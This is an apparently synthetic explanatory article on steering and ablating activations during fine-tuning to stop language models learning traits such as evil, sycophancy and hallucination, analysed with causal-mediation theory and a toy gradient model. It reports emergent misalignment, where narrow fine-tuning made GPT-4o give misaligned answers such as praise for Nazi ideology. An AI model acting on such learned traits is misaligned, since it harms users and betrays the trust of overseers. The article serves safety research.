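# Strength and timing of activation interventions during training: what they reveal about cause

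## What does it mean to alter activations while a model is trained?

Activation interventions during training change a neural network's internal state while the network is still learning. They are usually meant to keep the model from learning unwanted behaviour from its training data. For example, conversations used to teach a language model a subject or a house style may also contain flattery, invented facts or malice, and the intervention should let the model learn the subject or style without these. Whoever runs the training can choose how strong the intervention is and at which steps it applies. These choices affect how well the intervention works and can also provide evidence about why it works. A single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the intervention acts through the internal feature it targets or merely interferes with learning in general.

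### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it computes a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, until the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The list at a given layer and token is the activation, a vector h with several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads the running vector and adds its own output to it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives the rule as

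x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l; W)

where x_l is the vector that enters layer l, W stands for the weights, and F is whatever the layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a vector inserted at layer 20 stays in the sum for every later layer to read, unless one of them writes something that cancels it.

Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties of text. Activation steering uses these directions to change what a model generates. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the method as picking a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding that vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text. Researchers usually compute the vector by subtracting one average activation from another.

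A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow their recipe. For the trait "evil", the model answers each of a set of questions twice, once under a standing instruction to be an evil assistant and once under a neutral instruction. A second language model scores both answers for the trait from 0 to 100. The pair stays in the set only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50. The researchers then average the activations over the response tokens, separately at each layer, and subtract:

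v = (mean activation on "evil" answers) − (mean activation on neutral answers)

The recipe for extracting a persona vector can fail. When Grant and colleagues tried it on a different model, Qwen3-4B, the model refused nearly all of 1,000 requests to play evil, and none of its answers passed the filter. The direction they extracted separated refusals from ordinary answers, and training with it gave no protection. They had to compute Qwen3-4B's vector from text written by another model. So the label on a persona vector is a hypothesis that needs checking, normally by adding the vector to a working model and seeing whether the trait appears.

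### Fine-tuning, and what it teaches beyond the data

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. At each optimizer step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), works backwards to find how each weight affected the loss (the backward pass), and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on a smaller dataset. Training changes activations only indirectly, by changing the weights that produce them.

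Most experiments on activation interventions use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen. For each weight matrix W, training produces a correction BA, which the model adds to W. B is a tall matrix with r columns, and A is a wide matrix with r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 64 has 512,000 numbers to learn, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

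Fine-tuning often teaches more than the examples require. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazi ideology, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes, so the content of the answers cannot be the whole explanation.

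Betley and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that the same internal features drive many harmful behaviours. Training that strengthens such a feature on code would then strengthen it everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites as support the persona-vector research, which found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly enough to account for the effect. If this is right, these features are a definite place to intervene.

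### Adding the direction

Preventative steering, also a proposal of Chen and colleagues, adds the unwanted trait's vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning:

h' = h + εv

Here ε is the strength. Pushing the model towards evil during training is meant to make the final model less evil. According to Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, the rationale is that the optimizer then does not have to encode the trait in the weights.

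As a simplified example, suppose the loss on the training data is lowest when activations sit 5 units further along v than in the original model. Training without an added vector adjusts the weights until they supply all 5 units. If an added vector supplies 3, the weights need to supply only 2, and that shift of 2 remains after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 8, the weights learn to shift activations 3 units the other way, so removing the vector leaves the model further from the trait than the original was. Real training may not follow this pattern exactly, because the example assumes that only the position along v matters and that training runs long enough to reach the lowest loss.

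Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a probabilistic version for training on human preferences. They write the ideal result of such training as

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σᵢ (1/β) log cᵢ(x,y) + K(x)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, cᵢ scores how far the response shows concept i, β sets how tightly the trained model must stay near the starting one, and K is a constant for each prompt. Suppose steering makes the starting model more likely to produce responses with the unwanted concept. Then the first term already contains what that concept's own term would have added, and less remains for training to put in. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining away. The neat separation into terms holds only if the concepts are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption about real text.

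If explaining away is the right account, the loss on text that shows the trait should drop as soon as the vector is added. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) saw such a drop in most of nine set-ups for a related method, which replaces the vector with a frozen adapter trained on the unwanted trait.

### Removing the direction

Partial ablation does the opposite in the forward pass. With v rescaled to length 1, the dot product h·v measures how much of the activation lies along v, and the intervention subtracts a fraction α of it:

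h' = h − α(h·v)v

Ablation subtracts a fraction α of the component present at each token, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 removes the component completely. Steering instead adds the same vector at every token.

Steering and ablation also differ in the backward pass. Steering adds a constant, so it changes the gradient only by shifting the activations at which the gradient is evaluated. Ablation multiplies the gradient by I − αvvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, so only a fraction 1 − α of the training signal along v reaches earlier layers. At α = 1 none of it does, and the model has to fit the data in some other way.

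Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the α = 1 case with several directions at once. In Riché and colleagues' implementation, the model computes h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted concept. Candidate directions come from comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. A person or a language model then reads the texts that most activate each candidate and picks out the unwanted directions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that full ablation removes the feature itself, including anything along that direction that the task legitimately needs.

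### Removal before testing

Both interventions are used only during training. Researchers remove the added vector or the projection before testing the model, so it runs on its own weights. Ordinary steering instead acts while the model generates text. In the comparison condition of Tang and colleagues, for instance, the researchers subtract the vector while an unmodified model generates text, and the weights never change. After preventative steering, a low trait score cannot come from a vector suppressing the trait during the test, so whatever protects the model is in its weights. However, removing the intervention makes the test conditions differ from the training conditions, and a model could in principle learn the trait but show it only when the vector is present.

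Inoculation prompting is a related method that changes the training prompts instead of the activations. The training prompts include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the test prompts leave that instruction out. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Inoculation Prompting*, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in a separate paper with the same main title. A prompt's strength can be measured by how strongly it draws out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found that stronger prompts tended to protect better against the behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

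### What "dose" can mean

The obvious measure of an intervention's strength is its coefficient. Tang and colleagues sweep it from 0, which is undefended training, to 3 in steps of 0.25. Riché and colleagues use 5. These figures do not compare well across papers or even across models, because persona vectors differ in length and so do the activations they are added to. Grant and colleagues found that adding each model's own "evil" vector with a coefficient of 9 raised the initial loss by 3.3 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) on Qwen3-4B and by 7.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

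A better measure is the length of the added vector relative to the length of the activation, ε‖v‖/‖h‖. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) sets strength this way in models that have already been trained. It searches for the best strength between 0.02 and 0.8 when adding the vector at one layer, but only between 0.005 and 0.08 when adding vectors at every layer, so the number of layers also matters when comparing strengths. Vectors with the same relative length can still do different amounts of harm. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that typically 1 to 5% of a steering vector's squared length lies along directions to which behaviour is extremely sensitive, and that the useful range of coefficients is narrow.

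In ablation, α sets the strength. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on networks that have finished training; values above 1 reverse the component's sign. The number of directions ablated also matters. Riché and colleagues consider up to five per layer at three layers, and ablate those that a language-model judge rates at least 70 out of 100 for relevance to the unwanted concept. An intervention can cover all the tokens in a conversation or only those in the model's replies.

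The last thing to specify is the window, the set of training steps during which the intervention is on. The window's length is a poor guide to its effect, because the learning rate, which scales each update, can change during training. In the runs of Grant and colleagues, it rises over the first 3% of training and then declines steadily, so fifty steps near the start can move the weights much further than fifty near the end.

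### The running example

Grant and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of strength, so their set-up is described here in full. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba with 28 layers, on 4,681 responses that the same model wrote under instructions to be evil, filtered for the strongest examples. These responses are openly malicious, whereas the code in Betley and colleagues' training set contained security holes that were not disclosed. The experiment is therefore a milder test, of whether the trait carries over to new questions.

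The researchers train rank-64 adapters for three passes through the data (epochs) in batches of 32. Training takes 439 optimizer steps, or around 15 minutes on one H100 processor. They add the vector to the output of layer 20 at every token, usually with ε = 2. They chose this value by checking how much of a harmless habit, writing in capitals, the model could still learn from the same data.

For the test, the finished model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each, without the vector. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for evil and, under a separate rubric, for coherence. The original model scores 0 for evil, the undefended one about 92, and the one trained at ε = 2 about 33. The coherence score is needed because a broken model can also score low for evil. At ε = 100 the model produced strings of code fragments, and the sample answer that Grant and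 colleagues print from it scored 0 for both evil and coherence.

The ranking of conditions by these scores is much more reliable than any single score. When Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, scored the same answers, it did not significantly reverse any of the 5,005 significant differences between conditions that the researchers checked, but it shifted the average for some "evil" conditions by as much as 32 points. The error bars show the spread across the 200 answers but not the variation between training runs, so a small bump in a strength curve may be due to chance in a single run.

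## Why would strength and timing say anything about causes?

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model evil by building up one internal feature. Interfering with that feature more strongly should then weaken the trait more, and interfering should matter most while the model is acquiring the trait. Experiments that vary strength and timing rely on these two expectations, but each holds only under further assumptions that can easily fail in a neural network.

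### The chain from data to behaviour

At training step t, a batch of data passes through the model and produces activations, each with some component along the targeted direction. The activation gradient depends on what the data call for and on how large that component already is. It feeds into the weight update, and the updated weights produce slightly different activations at step t + 1. The last update leaves the final weights, which produce the behaviour at test:

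data → activation component at step t → weight update → final weights → behaviour at test

The quantity to track along this chain is the learned shift, M, which is how much further along the direction the trained model's activations lie than the original model's, with no vector added. In the earlier example, where the dataset calls for a shift of 5 units, undefended training gives M = 5 and steering at strength 3 gives M = 2. So steering raises the activation component during training but lowers M.

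A low trait score after such an intervention has at least three possible explanations. Under mediation, training on the data produces the trait by increasing M, and the intervention works by keeping M small. Under generic disruption, the intervention makes the model learn everything less well, including the trait. Under conditionalization, the model learns the trait but ties it to cues in the training context, possibly the added vector itself, that are absent from the test. More than one explanation can hold at once, and how much each contributes can change with the intervention's strength.

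A trait score that falls as strength rises is consistent with all three explanations, because a larger vector replaces more of M, does more damage, and is a more noticeable cue.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal inference has standard formulas for splitting an effect into the part that runs through a mediator and the part that does not. Let A = 1 stand for training on data that show the trait and A = 0 for training on comparable data that do not. Y(a) is the trait score at test after training on data a, M(a) is the learned shift, and Y(a, m) is the score when something holds the shift at m. Leaving out background covariates, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017), in *Mediation analysis with time varying exposures and mediators*, give these definitions, where E is an average over training runs:

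Total effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect compares two cases in which the model trains on the trait data and only the shift differs. In one case, the shift takes the value that those data would produce, and in the other, it takes the value that the harmless data would have produced. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, even when the relationships are not linear.

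In *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, the philosopher James Woodward works through the linear case, where you multiply the coefficients along each path and add the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trait data raise M by 5 units, that each unit of M adds 16 points to the evil score, and that the data add another 12 points without going through M. The total effect is 12 + 5 × 16 = 92 points, of which 80 are indirect. An intervention that held M at zero and did nothing else would leave a score of 12.

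All of these are effects of the data. The researcher measures them by intervening to change M and observing what happens to Y. The measurement is wrong if the intervention also affects Y other than through M, and whether it does is a separate causal question.

### When mediation implies a steady curve

Strength can change the trait score through M or by some other route:

dY/dε = (∂Y/∂M)(dM/dε) + ∂Y/∂ε

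The last term is the effect of strength with M held fixed. Mediation implies a steadily falling curve if greater strength always lowers M, a lower M always lowers the trait score, and the last term is zero. The third assumption is the exclusion restriction, which Woodward states for instrumental variables. These are outside influences that researchers use to test a suspected cause. The restriction is that the instrument may change the outcome only by changing that cause.

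Mediation does not require a steady curve, because the first two assumptions can fail while the third holds. In the earlier example, strength 8 gives M = −3, and behaviour may not keep improving once M is negative. The score also cannot fall below 0 out of 100, so a researcher who tries only high strengths will see no dependence on strength.

Experiments on finished models show such a turn. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by their indirect effect on a behaviour, such as refusing or writing in verse, and steered the top-ranked ones. As they raised the multiplier from 1 towards 10 and included more heads, success rose to a level that depended on the task, stayed there, and then dropped. They had chosen the heads for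 their causal role, so the drop at high strength is no evidence against it.

Nor is a steady curve sufficient. In the invented example M = 5 − ε, so mediation gives

Y = 12 + 16(5 − ε) = 92 − 16ε

Suppose instead that the feature contributes nothing to the score. All 92 points come from other sources, and each unit of strength removes 16 points by hampering learning. The score is again 92 − 16ε. The two curves coincide at every strength from 0 to 5, so testing more strengths in that range would not distinguish the two cases. Measuring M may not help, since a model that learns everything less well probably also acquires a smaller M. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs a second way of changing M, so that M and the amount of disturbance no longer vary together.

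### Interventions that change too much

An intervention that changes several causes of the outcome at once is "fat-handed". The ideal is the opposite, a change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls "surgical": if the outcome changes, it does so only because the targeted variable changed. The entry lists four conditions from Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. The intervention must

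- be the only thing that sets the targeted variable;
- have no route to the outcome that bypasses that variable;
- share no cause with the outcome that bypasses it;
- leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

Full ablation meets the first condition at the layer where it acts, because the component there is zero whatever the data contain. Steering and partial ablation do not, because the data still influence the component. This matters less for an instrument, which only has to change the suspected cause. The condition about shared causes is easy to meet because the researcher fixes the strength before training starts.

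The other two conditions are hard to meet. A vector added at one layer changes the input to every later layer, which also changes the gradients of many weights that may have nothing to do with the trait. Grant and colleagues found that at high strengths it also raises the loss sharply. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn that interventions on whole layers often have effects beyond their intended scope. Intervening on a single direction is narrower, but it still alters the activations that later layers receive.

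The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a medical case of the same problem. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, but they recover faster because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. In training, the obvious counterpart of a placebo is a random vector of the same length as the real one, which should disturb learning without targeting the feature. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues include a similar control when they steer randomly chosen heads. The comparison is fair only if the random vector disrupts learning as much as the real one, which equal length does not guarantee.

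Researchers can also credit an intervention's real effect to the wrong ingredient. Woodward illustrates this with a simplified history of cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of one form that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it, so a trial that raises the total can appear to help or to harm, depending on the mixture. A persona vector may likewise contain several features with different effects. The vector's curve would then combine those effects and could change shape from one model to the next.

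A Swedish study of school grades and drug abuse by Kendler and colleagues, which Woodward discusses, includes a partial check on the exclusion restriction. The researchers used month of birth as an instrument for grades because the youngest pupils in a class tend to get lower grades. After they controlled for grades, month of birth had no remaining association with drug abuse, as expected if it acted only through grades. The equivalent check in training is that strength should not predict the trait score among runs that end with the same M.

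The check is imperfect. Woodward points out that younger pupils may also be less mature, which could affect drug use directly. If another factor, such as the order of the training examples, influences both M and the trait score, comparing only runs with equal M can create or hide an association.

### The gradient argument and its limits

The practice of treating a dose-response curve as evidence of causation owes much to a lecture in occupational medicine. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), set out nine viewpoints from which to judge whether an observed association is causal. The fifth is the "biological gradient". His example was lung cancer among British doctors, where annual deaths per 1,000 rose with daily cigarettes:

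| Cigarettes per day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 |

Hill thought that this rise added a great deal to the fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often. Discussing the strength of the association, he said that a rival explanation would need some other feature of smokers' lives that went along with smoking, and with the amount smoked, so closely that researchers ought to be able to find it. A gradient is therefore persuasive when rival causes are unlikely to vary with the dose.

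The researcher sets the strength of an activation intervention, so there is no need to worry about habits that happen to accompany it, as there is with smokers. But the main rival explanation is that the added vector disrupts learning, and the damage it causes also grows with its length. A dose-response gradient therefore loses most of its power to tell mediation from disruption, which is the distinction at issue here.

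Hill was cautious about gradients. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, he wrote, the case would be "weakened, though not necessarily destroyed", and would need a more complex account of cause and effect. He added that a satisfactory measure of dose is often hard to find, which is also a problem for steering coefficients. He regarded none of the nine viewpoints as indispensable or as conclusive proof. For him, the question was whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls it ironic that the lecture became famous as a checklist, which Hill never intended. It also argues that some of the considerations may help little when they depend on many assumptions about a wider causal system.

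### What timing adds

Another of Hill's viewpoints is temporality, the requirement that a cause come before its effect. His account of a nickel refinery in South Wales shows what timing can establish. The refinery made certain changes in 1923, long before anyone recognized a hazard. From 1948 to 1956, 13 of its workers and pensioners died of nasal cancer, when about 0.1 deaths would have been normal, but nobody who had started work after 1923 developed the disease. No one had identified the substance responsible when Hill gave his lecture. The dates placed the cause in the refinery before 1923, but they didn't show which of the changes had removed it.

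A training window works similarly. If the intervention prevents a trait by keeping M small, it has to be on during steps whose updates affect the final M. A researcher can hold the intervention's strength and the window's length fixed, move the window through training, and see where the intervention makes a difference.

Moving the window is a second way to change M. Two runs with the same strength, equally long windows and similar learning rates in those windows can undergo similar amounts of disturbance and still end with different values of M. In such runs, the trait score should follow M if mediation is right, and the amount of disturbance if disruption is right.

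The harm from a disturbance also depends on its timing, because it most affects whatever the model is learning at that moment. Generic disruption while the model is acquiring the trait would therefore also lower the trait score, so a random vector applied in the same window is again the natural control. Later training can also undo the effect of steering. In the simplified example, if steering stops halfway and training continues on the same data, the loss again favours a shift of 5 units and the weights start to supply the missing 3. Steering only in an early window can therefore fail even if the feature is the true mediator.

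### Mediators that change over time

The formulas for natural effects assume a single exposure followed by a single value of the mediator, but training has hundreds of each. This matters because, as VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen show, estimating natural effects from data requires, among other things, that the exposure does not affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

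Training breaks this requirement at the second step. The first batch changes many weights besides those that supply M, and those other weights affect both how M develops afterwards and the final behaviour. The data therefore do not determine the natural direct and indirect effects, even if researchers measure everything in between.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen propose effects with a weaker requirement. They replace each individual's own mediator value with a random draw from a group:

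Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G₁)] − E[Y(1, G₀)]

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G₀)] − E[Y(0, G₀)]

For training, G₁ would be a history of M over all steps, drawn from runs on the trait data, and G₀ would be a history drawn from runs on the harmless data. Y(1, G₀) then describes training on the trait data while forcing M to develop as it does in harmless training.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure, but a researcher can train a model twice from identical weights with the same random seed, once on each dataset, and record M(0) and M(1) for what amounts to the same individual. The researcher could then measure the natural effects directly by forcing the recorded history of M from one run onto the other. This would require a way to control M that leaves the rest of training alone, so the exclusion restriction applies here too.

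Correlating M with the trait score gives much weaker evidence than intervening on M. Longer training, for instance, could increase both without either causing the other. Woodward cites a meta-analysis which found that most papers using mediation analysis did not meet the method's assumptions.

### Why ablating a finished model is not enough

Most causal work on language models concerns networks that have finished training. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect for that case as

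IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is an input, m is a measure of the output, and z is an internal component whose natural value is z₁. do(z = z₂) means the researcher sets z to z₂. The weights are the same in both terms. A large indirect effect shows that the finished model uses z to turn this input into this output.

In the training question, the cause is instead a dataset and the effect is the behaviour of the resulting model, with the weights being part of what changes in between. If ablating the evil direction in a finished model stops the malicious answers, the direction is necessary for expressing the trait in that model. But it may have had little influence on the updates that produced the trait. If the direction had been unavailable during training, the same data might have taught the same behaviour through other components.

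Researchers can also make the opposite error, because a feature can guide learning early on and become dispensable later, once other parts of the network do the same job. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers ablate one attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so a component that normally matters can appear unimportant. Researchers have to alter a feature during training to find out whether it shaped learning. Some have done this with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text.

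## What should the curves look like in theory?

In the earlier example, an added vector supplies part of a shift that the weights would otherwise learn. That example gives only the end point of training. To predict the effect of a window, we also need a rule for how the weights change at each step. We can work out a toy model with a single weight by hand, and comparing it with measurements shows which of its assumptions fail in a real network.

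### A toy model with one weight

This toy model is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. Let w be the amount of a trait in the weights. It starts at 0, and without steering the loss is lowest at w = 1. Steering adds ε during training, so the loss depends on the total:

L = ½(1 − w − ε)²

Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight at each step by

w ← w + η(1 − w − ε)

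The bracket is the training pressure on the trait. It vanishes at w = 1 − ε, and from any starting value w₀ the weight after T steps is

w_T = (1 − ε) + (1 − η)^T (w₀ − 1 + ε)

With η = 0.1 and T = 50, only 0.5% of the initial gap remains, so the starting value hardly matters. The strength curve is a straight line that falls to zero at ε = 1 and becomes negative beyond that.

Grant and colleagues also found that the starting point made little difference. They took a model that had already learned to be evil and steered it while training it further on evil data. At every steering strength they tried on both models, the drop in this model's score was within 2.8 points of the rise that steering prevented in the original model.

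For timing, number the steps from 0 to T − 1. Steering at step s alone lowers the final weight by

ηε(1 − η)^(T−1−s)

Each later step closes a tenth of what remains of the gap that steering opened, so training mostly undoes the effect of early steering. Steering only the first step lowers the final weight by 0.0006ε, and steering only the last step lowers it by 0.1ε. Steering only the first 25 steps lowers it by 0.067ε, and steering only the last 25 lowers it by 0.928ε.

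Generic disruption needs a different rule. A simple version slows learning without changing where it leads:

w ← w + ηg(1 − w)

Here g is the speed of learning as a fraction of normal. The table gives the final weight under both rules.

| Intervention | On for all 50 steps | First 25 only | Last 25 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | – | – |
| Steering, ε = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
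| Steering, ε = 2 | −0.99 | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| Learning at half speed | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Learning stopped | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Halving the speed of learning barely lowers the final weight, and even a tenfold slowdown leaves it at 0.39. The curve for this kind of disruption is therefore flat at first and falls late. Longer training would restore the trait, whereas under constant steering the weight stays at 1 − ε however long training continues.

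The two rules differ most in the last column. Late steering pulls the weight back down after it has risen, while a late stop only freezes it. For slowed learning, the position of the window makes no difference, because the remaining gap is a product of one factor per step and the order of the factors does not matter. Timing can matter for other kinds of disruption. For example, the effect of random noise in the updates fades over later steps, as the effect of steering does, so noise near the end would matter more.

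### When early steering should last

If steering only the first half of training had a large lasting effect, that would suggest path dependence, meaning that the final weights depend on the route training took. The toy model has no path dependence because its loss has a single lowest point and training always moves toward it. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, and early steering might influence which one it learns.

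However, this inference depends on a constant learning rate and enough steps for the weight to recover. If the rate instead declines linearly from 0.1 towards zero over the 50 steps, steering in the first half lowers the final weight by 0.44ε and steering in the second half lowers it by 0.48ε, so the large difference between early and late steering almost disappears. Slow learning has a similar effect, with reductions of 0.17ε and 0.22ε at a constant rate of 0.01.

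Grant and colleagues use a declining learning rate, so a lasting effect of early steering in their set-up would not by itself establish path dependence. A researcher would first have to work out how far the network could recover in the remaining updates. That may differ between traits, since a network can learn some features faster than others.

### Partial ablation can backfire

Ablation gives a differently shaped strength curve. If the intervention removes a fraction α of the trait's component, the later layers receive (1 − α)w, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor on its way back:

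w ← w + η(1 − α)[1 − (1 − α)w]

For any α below 1, the weight now moves toward 1/(1 − α). With half of the component removed, for instance, the loss is lowest at a weight of 2. When the researcher turns the ablation off for the test, that larger weight takes full effect.

The smaller gradient also slows learning. After 50 steps with η = 0.1, the final weight is 0.99 without ablation, 1.44 at α = 0.5, 1.08 at α = 0.75, 0.49 at α = 0.9 and zero at α = 1. Weak ablation therefore makes the trait worse while strong ablation suppresses it, even though the model has only one route from data to trait and mediation holds by construction. A real network could compensate for the missing component through other features, which would shrink or remove the hump.

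### Loss and training pressure in a real network

In the toy model, the training pressure is exactly the rate at which the loss falls as ε rises. The same relation holds in a real network. Steering replaces the activation h_t at every token t with h_t + εv, so the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨∇L(h_t), v⟩

where ∇L(h_t) is the activation gradient at token t and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. A researcher can measure the left side without any training, by running the model on the data at several strengths and recording the loss. The right side adds up the activation gradients along v. While the loss is still falling with ε, gradient descent pushes the activations, on balance, towards the trait. At the lowest point the pushes cancel, and beyond it they point away from the trait.

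Grant and colleagues summarize the pressure with a gradient cosine, which they average over tokens:

C = mean over t of cos(−∇L(h_t), v)

C is defined with a minus sign because gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive C means pressure towards the trait. Before any training, the measured C on the first 200 sequences of the evil data was 0.0122 without a vector and −0.0214 with the evil vector at ε = 2. Cosines range from −1 to 1, so in both cases nearly all of the gradient lies in other directions.

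The loss on the same data was 3.703 nats per token without steering. Among the strengths tested, it was lowest at ε = 0.75, and it had risen to 3.968 at ε = 2. The cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75, slightly before the loss minimum. The two points need not match exactly, because C gives every token the same weight, whatever the size of its gradient. In 44 such curves, covering two vectors, two datasets and various prompts, the sign change was within 0.41 of the loss minimum, and typically within 0.18.

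The identity holds for any vector, so this agreement is not evidence of mediation. Adding a random vector also creates pressure against that vector, and at ε = 2 a random vector of equal length raised the loss to 3.938, almost as much as the evil vector did. The slope at ε = 0 is more informative. It is close to zero for the random vector but negative for the evil vector, so the data contain something along the evil direction that the model has not yet learned. A vector for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) gives the opposite result on the evil data, with the lowest loss at a negative strength.

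### Where the toy model fails

In the toy model, the strength with the lowest initial loss is also the strength at which the model learns none of the trait. Grant and colleagues found a different pattern in real training. The evil score was still 63 out of 100 after training at ε = 1, which was already past the loss minimum, and it kept falling at higher strengths as the initial loss rose.

The toy model predicts the activations better. On evil text with no vector added, the original model's mean position along the evil direction was −22.8. Undefended training moved it to −16.8, a shift of +6. If the pressure vanishes at ε = 0.75, the toy model predicts a shift of 6 × (1 − 2/0.75) = −10 at ε = 2. The measured position was −30.2, a shift of −7.4, so the overshoot is real and roughly the expected size. Yet the model trained at ε = 2 still scored about 33 for evil, while the original scored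 0, so something besides position along the evil direction must also affect the behaviour.

Another simplification is that the toy weight moves exactly as the pressure directs. In a network, one small step of gradient descent on the weights changes the activation at token t by approximately

Δh_t ≈ −η J_t Σ_u J_uᵀ ∇L(h_u)

Here J_t is the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to the weights, and the sum is over all tokens u in the sequence. Gradients at other tokens therefore also affect how each activation moves, and the matrices can turn that movement away from the gradient direction.

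Grant and colleagues took a single training step on each of 100 evil sequences, once with the vector and once without, then removed the vector and compared the resulting activations. Steering shifted the change in activations away from the evil direction for every sequence at layers 20 and 24, and for 88% of them at layer 16. So the activation gradient is a fair guide to which way steering shifts an update, but not to the size of that shift.

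The gradient cosine predicted the final behaviour in some cases but not others. Adding the sycophancy vector at ε = 5 left the pressure along the evil direction positive, and the vector gave little protection against the evil data. The evil vector at the same strength made the pressure strongly negative along the evil direction on evil data and along the sycophancy direction on sycophancy data. It also gave some protection against both traits. The pressure reversed only on the evil data, because on the sycophancy data it was slightly negative even without a vector. For hallucination (inventing facts), the pressure reversed at a strength of about 1.14, but training at ε = 9 lowered the trait score only from 99 to 86.

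Replying in Spanish was the opposite kind of exception, because training at ε = 2 blocked the trait completely even though the cosine there was almost zero. The Spanish vector raised the initial loss by 3.6 nats at ε = 1.5 and by 4.5 at ε = 2, and the loss curve was level for a short stretch around ε = 2. By the identity, the pressure should be close to zero there, and the cosine went from −0.092 at ε = 1.5 to 0.002 at ε = 2 and −0.053 at ε = 3. The toy loss is a parabola with one turning point, but a real loss curve can have several, so the cosine at a single strength can mislead.

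### The exponential tilt and the logistic curve

A straight line cannot describe a score with a floor and a ceiling. A more realistic shape follows from the probabilistic account of Bhalla and colleagues. In terms of a single reward r, and with π₀ and β as before, their formula for the ideal result of training on human preferences is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

This is an exponential tilt: training multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reward partly reflects an unwanted concept u, the researchers use steering to divide that part out:

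π*₋ᵤ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) × [π₀(y|x)/π₀ᵘ(y|x)]^(λ/β)

Here π₀ᵘ is the starting model with the concept's vector added, and λ sets the size of the correction. For responses that the vector makes more likely, the last factor is below 1, which cancels some or all of the extra reward.

To get a curve from this, one also needs to know how steering changes probabilities. Bhalla and colleagues take their answer from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who treat a vector as changing the model's prior belief in a concept. On this view, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Examples in the prompt add to the log-odds separately:

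log-odds = aε + b + cN^k

where N is the number of examples, k is below 1, and a, b and c are constants to fit.

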